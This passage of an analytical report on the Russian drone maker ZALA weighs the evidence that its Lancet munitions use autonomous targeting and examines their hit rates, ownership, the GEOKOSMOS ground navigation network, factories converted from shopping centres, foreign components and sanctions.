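ZALA's advertising for the older models has come close to what Zakharov described. *IDEX 2025* (Novichkov, 2025) reported that AI in the attack drones provided "automatic search and identification of priority targets". This could describe a drone that applies Zakharov's ranking and then attacks, or one that marks objects of interest on an operator's screen. Nine months later, Novichkov wrote from Dubai that the new recognition software was on the Z-16E reconnaissance drone. *DSA 2026* (Mandal, 2026), written for Janes, reported that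 a representative of Rosoboronexport, the state arms exporter, said the same in April 2026. On a reconnaissance drone the software can find and track a target, but somebody still has to send a Lancet to attack it.

ZALA gives a much less dramatic account in *Russian Defense Ministry*, an undated piece based on TASS reporting. The company calls the Lancet's guidance "semiautomatic" and says that it adjusts the trajectory for weather and the target's movement. It also says that the Lancets strike "confirmed targets". ZALA has good reason to make its weapon sound advanced, so its choice of a word as modest as "semiautomatic" is telling.

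Ukrainian military intelligence reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, a week after Ukraine shot down a Lancet over Kyiv. It said that an operator guides the Lancet in real time, but that Russia is trying to add elements of autonomous targeting with modules based on Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for AI and robotics. According to ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions*, the agency released the information to strengthen sanctions. Emphasizing AI would help the case for restricting exports of AI hardware, so the agency's statement that an operator is still in control is more credible.

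The Jetson modules are weak evidence that a drone chooses its own targets, because the same computer can also run navigation or target lock. Cost would hardly stop ZALA from fitting them, although weapons developers told Euromaidan Press in *GUR* that Nvidia boards are expensive for disposable drones. A board costing a few hundred dollars adds only about one percent to the price of a $35,000 Lancet.

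Zakharov may still have run the experiments he described. A manufacturer can test an automatic mode on a few drones, even in combat, and still deliver thousands that depend on an operator. The army might reject the mode because it makes too many mistakes or endangers Russian vehicles, or might use it only when jamming leaves no alternative. By 2026 recognition software may have a larger role in ordinary strikes. That August, the pro-war Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika studied footage of a Lancet strike and supposed that the drone gathers several parameters of an object and then classifies it as suitable to attack. Lenta.ru's *Интеллектуальное наведение «Ланцета» оценили* (2026) quoted the channel's reasoning, which relied on the detection range and "indirect signs". Such evidence is consistent with Zakharov's account, but also with software that helps an operator who has already chosen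 the target.

The evidence for autonomy is stronger for a different Russian drone. On 6 July 2026 a drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that an AI system had chosen its final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising an investigation by The New York Times, identified the drone as a Molniya, not a Lancet. Investigators who examined Molniya wreckage found cameras and Jetson computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was unencrypted, so they could read code that showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. They believe that an operator chooses a place in advance and the drone picks a target there, such as a propane tank. This method is close to what Zakharov described three years earlier. No comparable evidence about a Lancet seems to be public.

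### How often Lancets hit

At IDEX 2025 ZALA published combat statistics for the first time. It claimed that Lancets had hit 3,000 targets between July 2022 and February 2025, including 353 tanks and 111 anti-aircraft missile systems. By November 2025 the claim was that they had destroyed over 4,000 targets, including more than 500 tanks. The totals imply roughly 100 targets a month in the first period and 110 in the second, so they are at least consistent with each other. But the February total was for targets hit, not destroyed, and a tank can survive a hit. The Ukrainian analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko told Ukrinform in *War of drones* that even the larger Lancet cannot penetrate a tank's frontal armour, though it can manoeuvre to hit weaker sides.

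Kovalenko also thought the small Lancet-1 could not defeat heavily armoured vehicles at all, but Zakharov had told Rogatkin that the smallest model destroyed a Leopard tank. They may have meant different drones, because the Lancet-1 of 2019 carried 1 kg and the upgraded Item 52 that Rosoboronexport offered in 2026 carries 3 kg.

ZALA did not say how many Lancets Russia had launched, so its totals give no hit rate. Safronov (2026), in *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets*, reported for the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi that a group in Russia's Sparta drone unit had launched about 100 Lancets in three months from mid-June and hit only three targets: a self-propelled gun, a dugout and a kiosk. Ukrainian air defences stopped most of the rest, and Russian troops destroyed some by mistake.

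This comes from Pavel Gubarev, a pro-Russian militant who was accusing the unit's commanders of wasting expensive drones. That gave him a reason to make the result look bad, and a Ukrainian outlet had a reason to repeat his account. But he had no obvious reason to criticize the Lancet itself, and he said the launches had gone well technically.

A hit rate of three percent cannot be typical if ZALA's total is roughly right, because hitting 4,000 targets would then take more than 130,000 Lancets. But the SSU's estimate of almost 5,000 ZALA drones of all kinds would imply that over 80 percent of Lancets hit something, which is hard to believe. That estimate may be out of date or too low, or ZALA may have exaggerated its total. The real hit rate is probably in between and must vary a good deal with the crew and the local air defences.

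In November 2026 ZALA said that the speed of a Lancet's dive makes escape almost impossible, according to Lenta.ru's *Удар «Ланцета» сочли неизбежным* (2026). That could be true even in Sparta's sector if the Ukrainians shot most of the drones down before they began to dive. Zakharov had said in 2023 that the Lancet was invulnerable except to physical destruction, which, if Gubarev is right, accounted for nearly all of the unit's losses.

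## Zakharov on the company: Kalashnikov's stake, shopping-centre factories and a ground radio network

In February 2015, at the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi, Kalashnikov announced that it had bought 51% of ZALA Aero. Kalashnikov's chief executive, Alexei Krivoruchko, declined to discuss the purchase further, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kalashnikov Pivots Toward Middle East to Offset West's Sanctions* (2015). Rostec's *Interest of Private Investors in Kalashnikov's Capital Increased to 75%* (2018) repeated the 51% figure. But in 2023 Romanovskiy found that Zakharov held 50.85% of CST and Kalashnikov held the rest. Kalashnikov appears to have given up control of its drone maker just as the army began to buy from it in bulk.

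There may have been no such dramatic change. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and companies, has undated, rounded register figures for CST that give Kalashnikov 49%, Zakharov 48%, a relative of his 1% and a company called Transkomplektholding 2%. Rostec has said that Transkomplektholding belonged to Krivoruchko, Kalashnikov's chief executive. Kalashnikov and Krivoruchko may therefore have held 51% between them, and Kalashnikov may never have had a majority in its own name. If the 2% later passed to Zakharov's side, that side would have had about 51%, close to Romanovskiy's figure, but no record of such a transfer seems to be public.

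The two figures may also describe different companies. "ZALA Aero" is a brand, and the OpenSanctions entry combines two Russian registration numbers, one issued in 2009 and the other, CST's, in 2010. The American sanctions notice in the Federal Register links Zakharov to "Limited Liability Company Zala Aero", while the British one lists him as the owner of CST. Kalashnikov could have bought 51% of one company and 49% of the other. For CST, at least, the recent figures agree. Kalashnikov's share is 49% in both the British sanctions list, as reproduced by the Latvian data firm Lursoft, and GUR's *Joint Stock Company Concern Kalashnikov*, an entry in a database run by Ukrainian military intelligence.

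A holding company, ZALA AERO JSC, has also existed since March 2024. OpenSanctions lists Zakharov as its owner, without giving a percentage, and Konstantin Abashkin as its director general. *How Sanctions Loopholes Allow the Makers of the Italmas Drone to Keep Operating*, a June 2026 analysis by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, found that financial investments made up 22.66 billion of the holding's 23.2 billion roubles in assets. Its revenue in 2025 was only 518 million roubles, but it received 2.7 billion in dividends, interest and other payments from companies it had invested in.

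OpenSanctions names three companies that the holding owns outright, and CST is not among them. Most likely, then, as of 2026 Zakharov controls the group and Kalashnikov still owns about 49% of CST. Rostec kept just over a quarter of Kalashnikov in 2018. If that hasn't changed, the Russian state indirectly owns about 12% of CST, Zakharov's main company.

### "A single network"

Three months after the Kalashnikov deal, ZALA bought A3-COM, a Russian maker of tactical radios. Zakharov, then director general, explained the purchase at a security exhibition in Moscow by saying that under its strategy to 2020, ZALA would make drones and also civil and military equipment "uniting all users into a single network". According to a Kalashnikov press release of 20 May 2015, A3-COM's radio links carried video, sound, flight data and other information and were built to resist interference.

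The purchase made sense for a drone maker, because a reconnaissance drone is of little use if its pictures don't arrive, and a company that makes its own radios can change them when an enemy learns to jam them. In April 2021 ZALA showed a drone navigation system that did not depend on satellites, as Fedutinov reported in *ZALA Aero unveils hybrid engine UAV and GPS-independent UAS navigation system*. By August 2024 the company was advertising software that joined all its "smart devices" under central control and coordinated the troops using them, according to TASS's *Russia's Zala UAV firm integrates smart devices into ecosystem with centralized control* (2024). That was four years after the strategy's end date, and the software covered only ZALA's own devices, not "all users".

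GEOKOSMOS is a much larger version of the same idea. Zakharov described it to the magazine TechInsider, and www1.ru (2025) had reported his remarks by 24 November 2025. He wants to build 12,000 ground stations, connected by fibre-optic cable, that would give drones communication and navigation. Each station would have software-defined radios, which can be reprogrammed to change their frequency and signal format. The radios would work between 30 MHz and 8 GHz, so a station could switch to another frequency if one was jammed.

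The fibre is for synchronising the stations, according to ZALA's summary of the interview. ZALA does not explain how a drone would find its position, but synchronised stations suggest a well-known method in which several stations transmit at the same moment and the drone measures the differences between the arrival times. It can then calculate its position from those differences and the stations' known locations. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a clock error of that size at one station can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres. A drone without an accurate clock of its own needs four stations to fix its position in three dimensions, or three stations and an altimeter.

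The number of stations is about right for this. Spread evenly over Russia's 17 million square kilometres, 12,000 stations would be some 38 km apart. A drone flying 100 metres above flat ground has a line of sight of about 40 km to an antenna near the ground, so on average it could receive three or four stations. The range would be longer with taller masts and shorter in hilly areas. Nobody would run fibre across the whole of Siberia, and ZALA talks of covering transport corridors and industrial centres first.

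Zakharov calls the system "a ground-based Starlink for flying objects". It would connect aircraft through transmitters on the ground, whereas SpaceX's Starlink connects users on the ground through satellites. He effectively acknowledged that Russia has no equivalent when he said, "If we can't deploy our Starlink in space, let's build it on the ground." Ground stations have an advantage against jamming because they are closer to the aircraft, so their signals arrive stronger. A navigation satellite is around 20,000 km away, 500 times as far as a station 40 km away, and with equal transmitters and antennas its signal would arrive 250,000 times weaker.

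The comparison with Starlink fails in the places where Starlink has mattered most in this war. A satellite network can cover a front line or open sea without anyone first building infrastructure there, while GEOKOSMOS reaches only to the radio horizon of its last station. Stations near the front would also be fixed targets, and their transmissions could reveal their positions. The network looks much better suited to flying drones inside Russia, where jamming meant to stop Ukrainian drones also disrupts Russian ones.

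ZALA unveiled the system in Kazan in August 2025. TASS's *UAV manufacturer Zala presents Russian counterpart of Starlink in Kazan* lists functions well beyond those Zakharov described, including mobile telephony, weather and earthquake data, electronic warfare, and detecting and "neutralizing" unregistered drones. The company also said that no other country had begun such a project. ZALA may be the first to plan so many functions for one national network, but ground-based radio navigation is older than satellites. The United States built LORAN during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union later built a similar system called Chayka.

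In his interview, Zakharov mentioned tests of the network in various regions. In 2026 Sergey Lyustarnov, a deputy general director of ZALA AERO JSC, said that GEOKOSMOS had operated in several regions for two years and would begin to expand on Sakhalin, in Russia's Far East, that year. He described it as a hybrid of satellite and ground networks, in which the ground network can work alone. According to ZALA, he also said the company was "artificially slowing down production" until officials settled the rules. That may be true, but a company short of orders could give the same explanation.

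CNews reported that ZALA signed a cooperation agreement with the Sakhalin government and the airline Aurora in June 2026. A month later, Erin (2026) reported in *GPS не нужен* that a drone had flown from Sakhalin to the Kuril Islands using GEOKOSMOS, the first flight of such length in Russia. The flight is the best public evidence that part of the system works, but one route needs only a few stations, and nobody has published how many of the 12,000 are standing.

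ZALA has continued to develop its military radios. At the Centre-2026 exercise in the Urals, its representative Vadim Shevchuk told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the company's secure link had a range of more than 250 km and that foreign firms could not copy it. The range is believable if one end of the link is high up, because an aircraft 250 km away has to be at about 3,700 metres to have a direct line to an antenna near the ground.

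### A factory in a shopping centre

In August 2022, after many Western brands had left Russia, Zakharov proposed turning empty shopping centres into drone factories. He said he had watched "the powerful factories built during the Soviet era" become shops and had long thought that industry would return. ZALA had a plan to convert the buildings to make three types of drone, which he called a way to increase production quickly. His son Nikita, who owns the ZALA group company Aeroscan, had already suggested the idea in 2020, according to local media cited by The Moscow Times.

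In the July 2023 television interview, Zakharov gave more practical reasons, saying that a shopping centre already has ventilation, air conditioning, fire protection and parking for the workers. Rogatkin added that converting one was cheaper than building a new factory. These are good reasons for light assembly work. Workers cut Lancet parts from carbon fabric, soak them in resin and bake them at only 60 degrees, according to MEMRI's transcript, so making them does not require a foundry.

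The first building was the Italmas centre in Izhevsk, whose name ZALA also uses for a long-range attack drone. Rogatkin said that Zakharov "simply bought out" a centre that had never recovered from its pandemic losses. *Drones attack a bathhouse*, a report by the independent Russian regional news site 7x7, contradicts him on both points. It identifies the buyer as Nikita Zakharov and reports that Italmas had never stood empty since it opened in 2015, even after the foreign brands left. The centre held shops, restaurants and a large bathhouse that some disabled residents used for rehabilitation. Romanovskiy's wording, that the purchase served the interests of the Zakharov family, probably explains the confusion over the buyer. Rogatkin's account of the centre's condition is harder to excuse, because Zakharov had proposed using empty buildings.

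On 28 December 2022 the new owner told some tenants to leave within a month, including businesses with leases of ten to thirty years. By early February only one of the three entrances was open, and visitors to the baths had to pass through a metal detector. A petition to move the factory to a safer place gathered 5,000 signatures in a month. Its supporters feared that the building would become a military target in the middle of a residential district. The petition accused Zakharov of "sabotage" for telling the whole world about a secret military enterprise. In a video of one exchange, a woman said that she and the other residents did not oppose the war or drone production and only wanted the factory somewhere else.

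Their fear was reasonable, since Euromaidan Press' *Major Russian drone maker expands production to Ryazan shopping center* (2025) described a converted shopping centre in another city as "a legitimate military target" and printed its coordinates.

Konstantin Suntsov, first deputy prime minister of Udmurtia, the region around Izhevsk, was the only regional official to answer the protests publicly. He said that as long as the owner kept to the law, officials had "no rights to interfere in his business". The authorities refused one resident permission to picket, and she said they warned her that certain agencies might keep protesters and their children on file for years. A group from Izhevsk then took 2,420 signatures to the presidential administration in Moscow, where staff advised one member to contact several ministries and the prosecutors.

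Katrina Selezneva, a regional deputy who called Zakharov "our Elon Musk", said other regions had offered him premises for free. If so, he had alternatives to Italmas. Staying in Izhevsk kept his trained workers and suppliers nearby, which may well have been worth the price of a shopping centre, but it also had disadvantages for residents.

The conversion went ahead. Rogatkin's report showed a factory of more than 50,000 square metres, big enough that Zakharov rode around it on a Segway. It also showed drone crews training in the former entertainment complex. ZALA now calls Italmas a research centre, and Zakharov has shown the emergencies minister around production there. In September 2023 Aeroscan bought a second shopping centre in Izhevsk, the Stolitsa, and another drone maker bought a third. By January 2025 the rival firm Supercam was clearing a centre of 17,250 square metres in Ryazan,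 only 460 km from Ukraine. Zakharov was evidently right that the method was practical, since his competitors adopted it.

Zakharov rejected using a conveyor belt inside the building, although the new owner's representatives had told tenants to expect one. ZALA instead divides assembly into what he calls "cascades", apparently separate groups of workers who join the fuselage and wings. He said "Grandpa Ford would probably cry" at this system, in which each group can have its own music and pictures but "entry and exit must be clearly timed".

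The arrangement suits a product that changes often, because a manager can retrain one group without stopping the whole line. But it is usually harder to keep the groups at the same pace and quality, which is presumably why Zakharov insists on the timing. He gave no figures for output per worker or for faults, so it is impossible to tell whether his cascades work better than a conveyor.

### State money and foreign parts

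In the same report, Rogatkin said the company had grown on income from oil and gas customers. He added that Zakharov believed he had built "a true working relationship" with the Defence Ministry by not demanding development money from the government. Zakharov himself was vaguer, calling the relationship "constructive" and thanking the ministry for the experience ZALA had gained by testing weapons in Syria.

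ZALA may have taken no development grants, and Romanovskiy's investigation does not mention any. But the state had been a customer for over a decade, with the 3.3 billion roubles in contracts described earlier, and state-controlled Gazprom was one of the biggest oil and gas customers. Of the 5.3 billion roubles in military sales in 2022 and 2023, 4.3 billion came from one buyer, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics. Aeroscan's revenue rose tenfold after the invasion, to 3.8 billion roubles in 2022, and it had contracts worth 2.5 billion with CST in 2022 and 2023. The shopping-centre factories therefore grew alongside military orders, whoever paid for the buildings. Trials in a war zone are also a form of state help, since few private drone makers could have arranged their own.

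ZALA's claim to be independent of imports is harder to accept. In an undated article, ZALA claims "record levels of localization" and says that mass-producing its own electric motors guarantees "complete technological independence" for that part. It gives no percentage and doesn't say whether it measures localisation by weight, cost or number of parts. The measure matters because a Lancet could be mostly Russian by weight, thanks to its airframe and battery, and still be unable to fly without foreign chips.

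The Institute for Science and International Security examined published photographs of Lancet wreckage and could identify only one component from a Russian company, the battery. ZALA says it makes the airframe and camera itself. The satellite navigation module came from the Swiss firm u-blox, and the motor appeared to be the AXI 5330, a Czech model popular with hobbyists. In some photographs, tape covered the motor's logo. The motor's manufacturer said it had stopped selling to Russia in 2022 and suspected a third party.

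Romanovskiy traced part of the supply chain. A Novosibirsk company, OMP, sold goods worth 1.4 billion roubles to CST in 2022 and 2023 while importing electric motors, aluminium products, screws and bolts from China. Its owner worked, or had worked, for both CST and Aeroscan. Another supplier, ID Solutions, used a company in Uzbekistan to buy goods, including products from Nvidia and the American firm Hitech Global. Before the war, it had traded directly with Hitech Global.

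ZALA may have replaced the Czech and Chinese motors since then, because a motor is much easier to copy than a processor. But in March 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence was still reporting Nvidia-based modules in Lancets. ZALA has also qualified its claims about GEOKOSMOS. In its summary of Zakharov's interview, it said Russian components gave the system "complete independence from external factors", but it later announced that the critical components were Russian and that it was still reducing the share of imported secondary ones.

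### Exports, sanctions and a criminal accusation

Asked about foreign orders in July 2023, Zakharov said that talks on setting up production lines were under way "on several continents". When Rogatkin suggested that customers were queuing, Zakharov replied, "Well, not in line, but the interest is steady." The group has offices in Peru and Kazakhstan, according to GUR's *Limited Liability Company CST*, and in November 2021 it agreed to supply seven drone systems to a Panamanian company. But there seems to be no public record of a foreign Lancet factory.

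Sanctions make such deals harder, since a foreign partner risks losing access to Western banks and suppliers. Ukraine first sanctioned CST in October 2021, four months before the full-scale invasion. Lursoft's *Lists of sanctions* dates Britain's sanctions to 8 February 2023. The European Union followed in June 2023 and the United States in November, according to BlackSeaNews' *OOO TsST (LLC TsST)*. Ukraine's sanctions lapsed for two weeks in autumn 2024 before a new decree extended them to 2034. GUR now lists nine jurisdictions that have sanctioned CST, including Switzerland and Japan.

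Zakharov himself escaped Western sanctions for longer, as Romanovskiy remarked in June 2023. Britain listed him that December as owner of CST and designer of the Lancet, according to Lursoft's *Alexander Vyacheslavovich Zakharov*. The United States, the European Union and Switzerland have also sanctioned him. The Swiss reasons, reproduced by OpenSanctions, include that he accompanied Putin and Shoigu on visits to Aeroscan's Lancet factory. StateWatch reported in June 2026 that Ukraine had sanctioned the new holding company, ZALA AERO JSC, but that the United States, Britain and the EU had not yet targeted it to the same extent as the older companies.

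Ukraine has also opened a criminal case against him. In its notice of suspicion, the SSU alleges that he aided an aggressive war as part of a group acting by prior agreement. Such a notice comes early in a prosecution, and no court has found him guilty.

The facts it relies on, that he owns the company and designs its drones, are hardly in dispute. Whether they make him guilty of this particular crime is less clear. Courts have generally treated aggressive war as a crime of those who direct a state's policy. In 1948, American judges at Nuremberg acquitted the directors of the chemical company IG Farben of waging aggressive war, although the firm had been vital to Germany's war effort.
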